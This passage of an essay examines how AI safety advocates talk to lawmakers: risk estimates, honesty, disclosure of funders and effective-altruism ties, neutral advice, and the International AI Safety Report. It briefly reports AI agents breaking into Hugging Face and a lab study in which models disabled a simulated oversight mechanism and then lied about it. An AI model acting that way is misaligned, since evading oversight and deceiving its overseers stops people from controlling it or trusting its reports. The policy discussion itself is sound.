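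Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that members showed an awareness of the subject that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe". Compared with Peters's question about scary stories, his statement marked a large change in what a politician could say without embarrassment. He did not have to settle how anyone would determine that an AI system was safe.

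Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also testified. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction risk very seriously, wrote in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Clark said many helpful things but "constantly pulled back from the brink" and emphasised lesser concerns. Mowshowitz believed that Anthropic knew the situation was worse than Congress realised and was hiding this for strategic reasons. This is the same complaint as the one about Matheny, but it has better support because Clark's chief executive had already publicly given a high probability of catastrophe. But a company's representative may disagree with his chief executive, or may think that a committee will be more receptive to a request for testing than to a prediction of disaster.

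### September 2026

Estimates of extinction risk reached a mass audience in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By 9 September his post had more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He put the chance of this within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

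These figures were in line with what prominent people had been saying for years. Geoffrey Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%. AI Impacts had been publishing its survey results since 2016. Such numbers had never caused this much alarm on their own, so the reaction was probably due to who was speaking and when. A man had quit his job over the danger, and a senior colleague who was staying had plainly agreed with him. AI had also improved dramatically over the previous year, which made the warning easier to believe.

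Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people read it as either a communications blunder or a way of advertising the company's power. It would have been peculiar advertising, since investors do not usually like to hear that a company cannot control its future product. Coxon's resignation is even harder to explain as marketing. But outsiders cannot be sure of either man's motives, and their estimates could be wrong even if both were sincere.

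Axios described researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect". It reported that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but that most other people hear it as a safety warning. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

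The comparison with aircraft is unfair in one respect, because engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from tests and past accidents, while AI researchers have no similar evidence for extinction. Yet few passengers would be reassured to hear from the head of safety that 10% was only a rough guess. They would want to know why the company was building the aircraft. The public may have misunderstood how researchers arrive at their numbers, but it was right that a developer who cannot rule out a 10% risk of extinction should have to justify building the technology.

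Russell has made a similar argument while doubting the numbers. In PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. The economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25%, for instance, seemed to him just a best guess. Russell thought people should instead demand confidence that the risk from AI was no greater than background risks such as asteroids. The public would then not have to choose between one expert's 10% and another's 25%, since both are far too high. A company would have to show that its system met the standard, which nobody currently knows how to do.

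Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, three years after publishing the estimates that made him one of the field's best-known pessimists. According to Axios, he expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence unless developers first made alignment more robust, meaning that AI systems would more reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. He added that most people could die from this loss of control. He gave no percentage, but his statement is more useful to a politician than a bare p(doom) because he named the condition that would have to change. It is also easier for a board member to defend than a number that reporters could use in calculations or headlines.

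In Washington the attention produced meetings and proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was arranging to brief other senators the following week on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers". Blumenthal was asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face investigation and promoting his bill for compulsory audits. These were real steps that a senator could hardly have taken in March 2023 without ridicule. But a briefing doesn't oblige a company to do anything, and neither does a bill until Congress passes it. Axios described the alarm in Congress as only "slowly intensifying", while the post had reached a huge audience in days.

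The delay may mean that politicians have heard the number but don't believe it. One person who follows Washington argued in an online discussion that if the US government thought AI companies had a 25% chance of killing everyone, federal agents would already be raiding their offices. The same person wanted to ask national security officials which measures they would support at each level of risk. If officials said they would back a ban at 5%, their failure to back one now would suggest they think the risk is lower. If they would not back one even at 25%, researchers could spend years refining their estimates without changing policy.

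Voters may first push Congress to act on AI for reasons other than risk estimates. Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before most of them had heard of p(doom), and a member of Congress can campaign on these issues without citing a probability.

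## Openness about worries and affiliations in private meetings

Most conversations between AI safety advocates and politicians take place in offices, with no transcript. An advocate recommending a bill on AI testing has to decide how directly to state her worst fear, and whether to mention who funds her work and which movement she belongs to. People tend to treat both decisions as questions of honesty, but the excuses for silence differ. An advocate can say she didn't have time to explain why AI might kill everyone, but she can't say that about naming a funder, which takes about five seconds.

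### Silence as a form of lying

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused many people in AI safety of lying about how worried they were. Leahy ran Conjecture, whose staff launched the Control AI campaign, and Alfour worked with him. When they talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting the development of AGI, they kept hearing that stopping would be best but was politically impossible, and that anyone who demanded it would lose credibility on the measures that could pass. People told them it was therefore better to support those measures, say nothing false and keep quiet about the rest.

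Leahy and Alfour replied that people who hide their beliefs are lying if they can predict that this will mislead others, whatever their intentions. Their main example was responsible scaling policies. Some safety researchers privately thought that a saner world would stop AGI development at once, but praised these policies much more loudly than they stated that belief. The Alignment Research Center called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. When Leahy and Alfour then asked for a halt, people told them that most of the safety community disagreed. Leahy and Alfour wrote "YOU ARE the Overton window" in reply to advocates who felt constrained by it.

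They also thought an advocate should be honest even if honesty reduced their influence so much that a catastrophe became more likely, and that people underestimate the damage done by evasion. Junior staff copy leaders who evade questions, and evasion misleads potential allies as well as opponents. They admitted that whoever spoke out would suffer for it in the short term. They hoped that the Alignment Research Center and Open Philanthropy would jointly announce that the chance of everyone dying was above 10%, after which safety staff at AI companies could repeat it.

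In the most popular comment under the post, a reader objected to the word "lying". The commenter thought most people would call this behaviour misleading, or perhaps a lie of omission, and that the harsher word forced others to defend themselves before they could discuss advocacy. Another reader found this objection pedantic, saying that everyone had understood the post's point and few were answering it.

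The same commenter made the better objection that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. Similarly, someone could think that a perfect society would pause AI development and still support scaling policies in this one. This is a good defence of second-best proposals, but it works partly because everyone assumes that a wage campaigner would like more. Few politicians in 2023 would have guessed that a researcher recommending a scaling policy wanted the whole field to stop.

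Leahy and Alfour's rule is also hard to follow for people who speak for a principal. They wanted everyone who held this belief to state it publicly, but a legislative assistant who posted that AGI development should stop would probably have to leave the job.

### Jimenez and Habryka on where to draw the line

Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, used to make much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour. Moving to Washington made her more sympathetic to people in government. She explained why to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in the 2023 dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*.

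Part of the reason was the risk of losing standing. Jimenez had heard secondhand of at least one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staffers told her people would react badly to the subject, but gave no specific evidence. None of this changed her mind much, because she already expected most people to find the idea weird. She thought an advocate should ask whether speaking up would make people more likely to do something useful later, even if it hurt the advocate now.

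She also found the subject hard to explain because of inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense. To see why fear of an AI takeover supports a reporting duty, a staffer might have to accept that companies could soon build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to give such systems reliable goals, and that a report could warn the government in time. Explaining any one of these steps could take a whole meeting. Jimenez was therefore tempted to mention extinction briefly and move on to something true that needed less explanation, usually the danger that terrorists or hostile states would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

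Jimenez was uneasy about this, because the staffer might leave thinking that terrorists were her main concern. She also noticed what she called a "missing mood" when advocates say, as they often do, that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that governments must balance innovation with safety. She didn't consider this a lie, but people who say it don't sound as if they think everyone might die. An official who hears it may put "catastrophic risk" in a press release without taking a 10% chance of doom seriously. Sherman Kent had the same worry about the word "improbable".

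As one remedy, she considered opening meetings by saying that she was deeply afraid of human extinction within a decade and that the reasons would take a while to explain. But a grave tone can get a visitor ridiculed and dismissed. She thought the right tone depended on whether the visitor wanted a policy adopted soon or wanted the official to share her alarm. She added that many people in the field don't think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, and they shouldn't exaggerate their worries either.

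Habryka sympathised with anyone who struggled to explain the subject. His own contractors and donors often mistook his work for something more familiar, and some thought he ran a web start-up. He was much less sympathetic to people who asked others to hide their beliefs or connections, and he thought Jason Matheny's answer to Senator Peters was also a kind of concealment.

Habryka mostly meant connections to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their time and money. Many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Habryka had often heard that people in Washington recruited fellow effective altruists into important policy jobs, asked them to play down how well they knew one another, and punished those who talked openly. This was hearsay. He pointed out that people who hide such a practice also hide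 any problems it causes.

Jimenez first compared ties to effective altruism to a romantic relationship, which a couple may reasonably keep private. But she noticed that the couple's reason is personal, while people hide these ties because they might hurt their ability to get things done. A few people in AI governance, all outside Washington, had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked how they knew each other. This upset her, because they would have treated an honest answer as a betrayal. Asking friends to stay quiet puts their reputations at risk too, which staying quiet about one's own history does not.

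Habryka thought people could justify keeping a secret only if they expected others to do something quite unreasonable on finding out. Believing that others' concerns were mistaken was not enough. He would, for example, help dissidents hide from a dictatorship, or a gay friend hide from a hostile society. In his view, effective altruists lost any claim to this exception in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's most visible donors and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. He had also lobbied successfully in Washington, and Habryka struggled to tell Bankman-Fried's methods from those that other effective altruists were using there.

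Jimenez thought some of the stigma was unfair because journalists usually mentioned FTX without adding that the movement had thought hard about catastrophic AI risk. As a compromise, she decided to answer honestly if asked, never to ask others to play down a connection, and otherwise to feel free not to mention it. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on the listener knowing what to ask, and a staffer who has never heard of effective altruism won't ask a visitor whether she belongs to it.

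### Applying the onion test

The onion test, which Chana Messinger and Andrew Critch proposed in 2022, applies regardless of what the listener asks. It treats what people know about someone as layers, with strangers seeing the outermost one. Each layer may hide information but must not mislead people about what kind of things the inner layers contain. A listener who later learned everything the speaker thinks should not be surprised.

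Suppose a visitor gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, mostly through loss of control. A grant from Coefficient Giving pays her salary. She introduces herself to a Senate staffer like this:

"I work for a non-profit on AI and national security. Terrorists may soon be able to use AI to design a biological weapon, and a reporting law would help the government see that coming."

All of this is true. But six months later, the staffer might read an interview in which she says that AI itself could kill everyone, and then discover that her funder also pays for several other groups that have visited his office. He would reasonably feel that she had managed him. She could have passed the test with a slightly longer introduction:

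"I work on catastrophic risks from AI. My biggest worry is that we'll lose control of very advanced systems, and I can explain why if we have time. I'd like to start with biological weapons, because a reporting law would help with both. Coefficient Giving funds us and many other groups with the same worry."

She has still not disclosed her 20% or her friends' names. She has also avoided the problem of inferential distance by stating her conclusion without trying to prove it. She may still not have conveyed the mood, since anyone can say "lose control" in a flat voice. Leahy and Alfour would probably want her to say it in public as well, but she has not misled the staffer about her priorities.

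Speakers can find it difficult to guess what would surprise someone else. A person whose colleagues all discuss their p(doom) over lunch can forget how strange a 20% chance of AI catastrophe sounds to a Senate staffer, so she might benefit from trying her introduction on someone outside the field.

### Accounts of meetings with politicians

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. He worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, and described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with a LessWrong user called hath. The vast majority of people he asked in AI governance had never spoken to congressional staff about anything, and one fairly prominent person told him not to go.

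Wasil expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most were open to the idea. Some were already worried about an AI like Skynet, which turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Staffers also had perhaps a hundred other priorities, and many wanted someone to explain what a large language model was. People often seemed sincerely concerned about extinction, but they had no plans to work on it and were glad that somebody else was.

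He was open about his concern about loss of control, but he listed it among other dangers and rarely made it his main point. He thought he would probably emphasise it more if he did the meetings again. He was surprised by how strongly his own side, the safety community in Washington, discouraged "high-directness advocacy", by which he meant telling people what you believe, not just the parts that will appeal to them. He accepted that some colleagues would lose influence if they were completely direct.

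Wasil estimated that about four staffers (three Democrats and one Republican) both cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill forward, or roughly one for every 12 to 18 meetings. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

Wasil also warned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time. A reader who had tried AI policy work in Washington wrote, more harshly, that the least powerful members of Congress are the easiest to reach and that their staff exist partly to make people feel heard. Better evidence came from the minority of staffers who later sent Wasil questions, introduced him to colleagues or wanted to work with him on proposals. The statement on extinction came out during his trip, and he began to cite it in meetings. He didn't report the meetings before and after its release separately,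 so they can't be compared.

Control AI later took a much more direct approach in Britain. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three publicly backed a campaign statement that acknowledged an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most powerful systems. People had told Control AI at the start that no lawmaker would support such strong wording.

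García Martínez began by handing lawmakers the 2023 statement and letting them read the signatures of Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. Then she explained what worried the signatories. She avoided opening with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a lawmaker would immediately ask how, and she thought an adviser from a campaign group lacked the authority to make that case alone. If lawmakers suspected the companies of hype, she pointed to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the danger, and to staff who had given up shares to do the same.

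This method gets past inferential distance by relying on other people's authority, at least for the first few minutes. It also draws out objections that might never come up in a politer conversation. One parliamentarian told her that no company would build an unacceptably dangerous system because its board would stop it, and she asked whether boards always prevent harm. Wasil put loss of control somewhere in the middle of his list, so he may have had fewer chances to answer such objections.

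Her result is encouraging for advocates of directness, but it does not show that directness led to the signatures. People who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more interested than those who ignore the invitation, and signing a campaign statement is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Her result also cannot be compared with Wasil's four staffers, because he was counting people who might help to pass a bill, while she was counting public signatures from politicians in another country, up to two years later. Both accounts are self-reports without a comparison group. A campaign with enough meetings could get better evidence by choosing at random which offices hear about loss of control first and which hear about biological weapons first, then checking six months later what each office had done.

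Fear of AI doesn't always lead to a bill, even when someone expresses it directly. In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation. A year later he was co-chair of a House task force on AI and had become harder to persuade. He told Politico that perhaps people should be scared, but that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. He said the danger was "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026).

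By the autumn of 2026 some politicians were seeking out the most direct advocates. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. But when he went to Washington to meet one representative, about six members of Congress came through the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the story and noted that Soares's book had persuaded Representative Greg Casar. The break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation probably explain most of the change, since Soares had been blunt for years, but the members who came in at least knew what he thought.

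### Politico and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal's office had one who had come straight from OpenAI.

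A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Critics told Politico that this case was improper because Open Philanthropy cared about the outcome and had ties to companies that new laws would affect. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had testified alongside Matheny that March, feared that Congress would adopt the funder's priorities without knowing about the conflicts.

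The people named disputed much of this. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that nobody involved was trying to make money. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals, a claim many experts doubted. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said it did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. He did not say what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy. The senators' offices answered largely in line with their profession's norms. A spokesman for Martin Heinrich said the senator decided his own policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow.

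An August 2022 description of the fellowship complicates the denials. In it, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon later removed this wording from its website.

Bordelon showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but he did not show that any fellow had changed a bill on a funder's instructions. Funders can still influence Congress without giving instructions. Congress is short of technical staff, so a donor who offers free experts on one kind of danger will probably get that danger more attention. Other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows, so a rule that made every fellow's funding public would be fairer than one aimed at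 Horizon.

The arrangement was also less secret than some readers believed. Bordelon found several of the fellows' placements, and the one fellow's past at OpenAI, on Horizon's own website. A few days later, Fortune (2023) wrote in its AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The information was already public, but a staffer who met a fellow would have needed a reason to look it up.

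An email from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, is harder to defend as open. In April 2023 he sent members of a policy network a proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said the proposal was not final, which is the usual defence of private drafts. But the staffers, who help write laws, had already seen it when opponents of licensing had not.

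RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring for work on AI and biosecurity. In December, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Politico, 2023) reported worries among RAND employees that the organization had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas. RAND staff had also helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. RAND's spokesman defended the work as ordinary research and analysis that it shared with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

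Jimenez and Habryka were both glad that Politico had exposed the network. Jimenez wished its members had described it themselves first, and she thought the exposure had so far done very little to block their work. They talked about publishing a frank account with names in it. Habryka couldn't easily write it because he had promised confidentiality to too many people. He was also afraid of making enemies, and Jimenez was afraid of damaging good plans.

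### Effective altruism as a political target

Critics of AI regulation soon used the reporting. In a letter to RAND the following year, the Senate Commerce Committee cited Politico's findings about the executive order. The committee accused RAND of close ties to technology companies that stood to benefit, and noted that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

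Some of those involved have since tried to reduce the appearance of conflicts. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer answers the accusation that he was lobbying to enrich himself, but it does less to resolve the broader conflict, because the charity has more to spend if Anthropic does well.

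The attacks became much fiercer in September 2026. A few days after Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. Within the week, senior figures in the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of the president saluting. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026), whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement, recalled in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that he had at first taken the post for satire. He thought the administration had misunderstood an effort to save lives and prevent catastrophes.

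A White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families", mocking members who worry about farmed animals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics called these attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

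In 2023, Habryka had worried about a reaction like this. He feared that the public would discover a close-knit group with a strong ideology that had suddenly gained power in government, and would respond as Americans did in the McCarthy era, when politicians hunted for hidden communists. He argued that people who cannot tell who belongs to a group have little choice but to be paranoid.

He was right about the paranoia, but secrecy probably wasn't the main cause. The administration attacked after people with known ties to the movement had openly asked for a slowdown. Yáñez-Richards (2026) explained in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that Trump and his allies regard such warnings as an obstacle to economic growth. Effective altruists would still have disagreed with them about this even if they had disclosed every grant and friendship.

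Critics even drew some of their evidence from what people had disclosed openly. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, set out to prove that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a slowdown. One of its targets was Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight AI Standards. That group had supported an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. The Stanford Review reported that Hedley had held an account on effective altruism's online forum since 2015 and had spoken at one of the movement's conferences. It also noted that his colleague Steven Adler had donated to a political committee that got most of its money from a group funded mainly by Anthropic.

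These facts show that some of the organisers moved in the same circles and probably shared some views. They are poor evidence of a plan, because people who had reached the same opinion separately could easily join the same forums, attend the same conferences and make similar donations. The paper's case would be stronger if it cited, for example, messages from before the Hugging Face break-in that assigned people roles. Earlier in the year, The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement, made similar accusations about a group called Humans First.

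Some effective altruists responded to scrutiny by explaining themselves. According to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up.

Amodei has distanced himself from effective altruism and says he is not part of the movement. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of the movement's best-known charities, was once Amodei's roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. People can leave a movement, and family ties to it do not make someone a member. Still, a senator who had heard only the denial would probably be surprised to learn of these ties. By the onion test, Amodei would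 do better to say that he no longer considers himself a member and to mention the family connection at the same time.

Naming Coefficient Giving in the first minute could now end a meeting with a Republican office for an advocate with less to fall back on. Habryka would have excused concealment only from listeners likely to do something quite unreasonable, and some advocates could argue that an administration that attacks their movement by name is now such a listener. But concealment has also become much harder. In September, the blogger DataRepublican promised in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* (2026) to publish a map of the movement's network. With maps like that online, a staffer can look up a visitor's name and may know who pays her before she arrives.

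## Neutral advice and advocacy

Staffers can look up a government scientist's old papers and interviews as easily as they can look up an advocate's funders. The advocate can tolerate this scrutiny because nobody expects her to be neutral, but the scientist needs people to trust her test results even if they strongly dislike what she once wrote.

### Pielke's four roles

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke describes four roles that scientists can take when their work bears on politics. Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may let anyone download and run an AI model that can break into servers. A pure scientist would publish a paper on how the model finds flaws and leave the minister to discover it. Pielke doubts that this role really exists, because funders expect research to be relevant to something. A doctoral student working on the mathematics of neural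 networks comes close, though. A science arbiter answers questions that research can settle, such as how often the model breaks into a fully updated server. Government AI institutes mostly do this kind of work.

An issue advocate tries to narrow the minister's choice, often to a single option. Control AI does this when it asks for regulation of the most powerful systems, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor when they argue against limits on downloadable models. An honest broker explains the options and may add new ones. The broker would set out the likely consequences of allowing the release, delaying it until software makers have fixed the flaws, restricting the model to approved security firms, or banning it. Pielke compares the role to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without telling them where they should. Civil servants have a duty to do much the same in private.

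The roles come from a two-by-two grid, explained in a review in American Scientist. One axis concerns democracy. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, interest groups compete and scientists lend their knowledge to one of them. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, experts clarify the options and others choose. The other axis concerns whether researchers can establish the facts first and hand them over, or whether the decision at stake affects which facts are worth having. The honest broker combines Schattschneider's view of democracy with the belief that the decision affects which facts are worth having.

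Pielke thinks democracy needs advocates, including scientists. He objects to what he calls the stealth issue advocate, who passes off a political preference as a scientific finding. A tester who reports that a model is "too dangerous to release" risks doing this. Her tests can show what the model does, but whether it is too dangerous depends on how much danger the country should accept.

People also switch roles within a conversation. At a Senate hearing in March 2023, Jason Matheny declined to forecast AGI and then recommended outside audits and checks on computing power. By Pielke's definition, the recommendations were advocacy, though fairly mild.

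### Apparent neutrality and its critics

Few people learn enough about AI to advise a government without forming strong opinions about it, so a neutral adviser is usually someone who has opinions but behaves neutrally. A tester who privately expects a catastrophe can run the same tests as a sceptic, report a harmless result as readily as an alarming one, and leave her forecast out. Others may still doubt her neutrality, depending on what they know about her. The Civil Service Code asks British officials both to behave neutrally and to be trusted to do so.

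Apparent neutrality is useful because a minister from a party that dislikes regulation can act more easily on a test result that doesn't come from a known campaigner for regulation. But readers cannot allow for opinions they don't know about, and a neutral tone can hide choices that depend on values, such as which risks a report covers, how much evidence a risk needs before it gets a chapter, and which dissenters deserve a mention. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy because he thought it had slipped assumptions into its analysis.

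Neutral advisers may also understate a danger. The historian Naomi Oreskes and several colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to err on the side of "least drama", making cautious predictions partly because they feared looking alarmist. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who think inaction endangers society have a moral duty to promote the policies they believe follow from their findings.

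An AI researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction might question whether she should stay neutral. But Pielke's honest broker has to be neutral only about what to do, not about how bad things are. She could tell a minister that she thinks AI may well kill everyone, explain why, and then describe four possible responses without choosing one. Many officials would find this harder than it sounds, because anyone who hears the forecast will guess which response she prefers.

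### The International AI Safety Report

Pielke thinks that committees make better arbiters and brokers than individuals do, since everyone has biases and almost nobody knows everything that matters to a policy. The most ambitious attempt at such a committee in AI came out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments asked for a shared body of evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The first edition of the resulting report appeared in January 2025, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026.

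Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and leads a team of more than 30 writers. Specialists outside the team comment on early drafts. A full draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which suggestions to adopt. Governments therefore could not veto a sentence, whereas they can in the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. The report lists China among the countries that nominated panel members, but not the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

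The contributors disagreed sharply about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were senior advisers, but so was Arvind Narayanan, and Sayash Kapoor belonged to the writing group. Their differences show in the section on loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could be so severe. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This is more useful to a minister than a bare statement that experts disagree, because she can ask for evidence on each point.

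The section also describes a laboratory study in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues add that such behaviour appears in rudimentary forms in particular laboratory settings, and that the models usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

However, the section gives no probability of losing control and does not say how many experts hold each view, so a reader can't tell whether those who find it implausible are a small minority or most of the field. Citing surveys such as AI Impacts' would at least have shown that the worry is common among AI researchers. The report is more specific about the speed of progress. It includes forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster improvement.

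Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. They describe the trade-offs and leave the choice to governments. On loss of control, for instance, they point out that keeping AI out of critical settings may sacrifice some of its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards are inadequate. Still, some of their sentences come close to advising governments to act. They write in one heading that combining several safeguards "offers more robust risk management", and elsewhere that dealing with loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation".

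The largest value choice is probably the report's scope. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose this focus because uncertainty is greatest there and because they wanted to complement a United Nations panel with a broader remit. They disclosed and defended the choice, so it wasn't covert advocacy. But someone like Janet Haven, who wanted Congress to begin with the harms Americans were already suffering, could reasonably say that they had taken a side on priorities.

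The report can also be criticized for understating danger, mainly because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. It told policymakers that current systems "lack the capabilities" to cause a loss of control and that long-term autonomous operation was not yet feasible. In July, five months after it came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't refute the report, because OpenAI stopped the agents. But a minister who remembered only the reassurance would have been badly prepared for the break-in. When the technology changes every few months, a committee that waits for published studies will often be late, even if its members are honest and aren't trying to sound calm.

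### Yoshua Bengio as chair and campaigner

Bengio's position goes much further than the report's. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The following year he supported SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The report he published less than four months later recommended none of these measures.

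The report's chair keeps neutral advice and advocacy in separate documents. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. Readers have to look elsewhere for his views on what governments should do, but they can find them in minutes.

The separation is imperfect. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI systems that make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. The report lists research on such "non-agentic" systems among the potentially promising ways to address misalignment. The mention is two sentences long, and the report's first page names LawZero as one of Bengio's affiliations. A critic could still ask whether a different chair would have included this research.

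Bengio's openness about his campaigning probably protects the report better than silence would. If he had concealed it, readers who relied on the report and later found out would have reason to feel deceived, but he passes the onion test easily. The presence of Narayanan and Kapoor also helps, since they would quickly have noticed a text that argued for restrictions. It would be hard to find a scientist who understands the subject well enough to lead the work and has no known opinions on it, though such a chair might seem safer.

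### Experiments on advocacy and credibility

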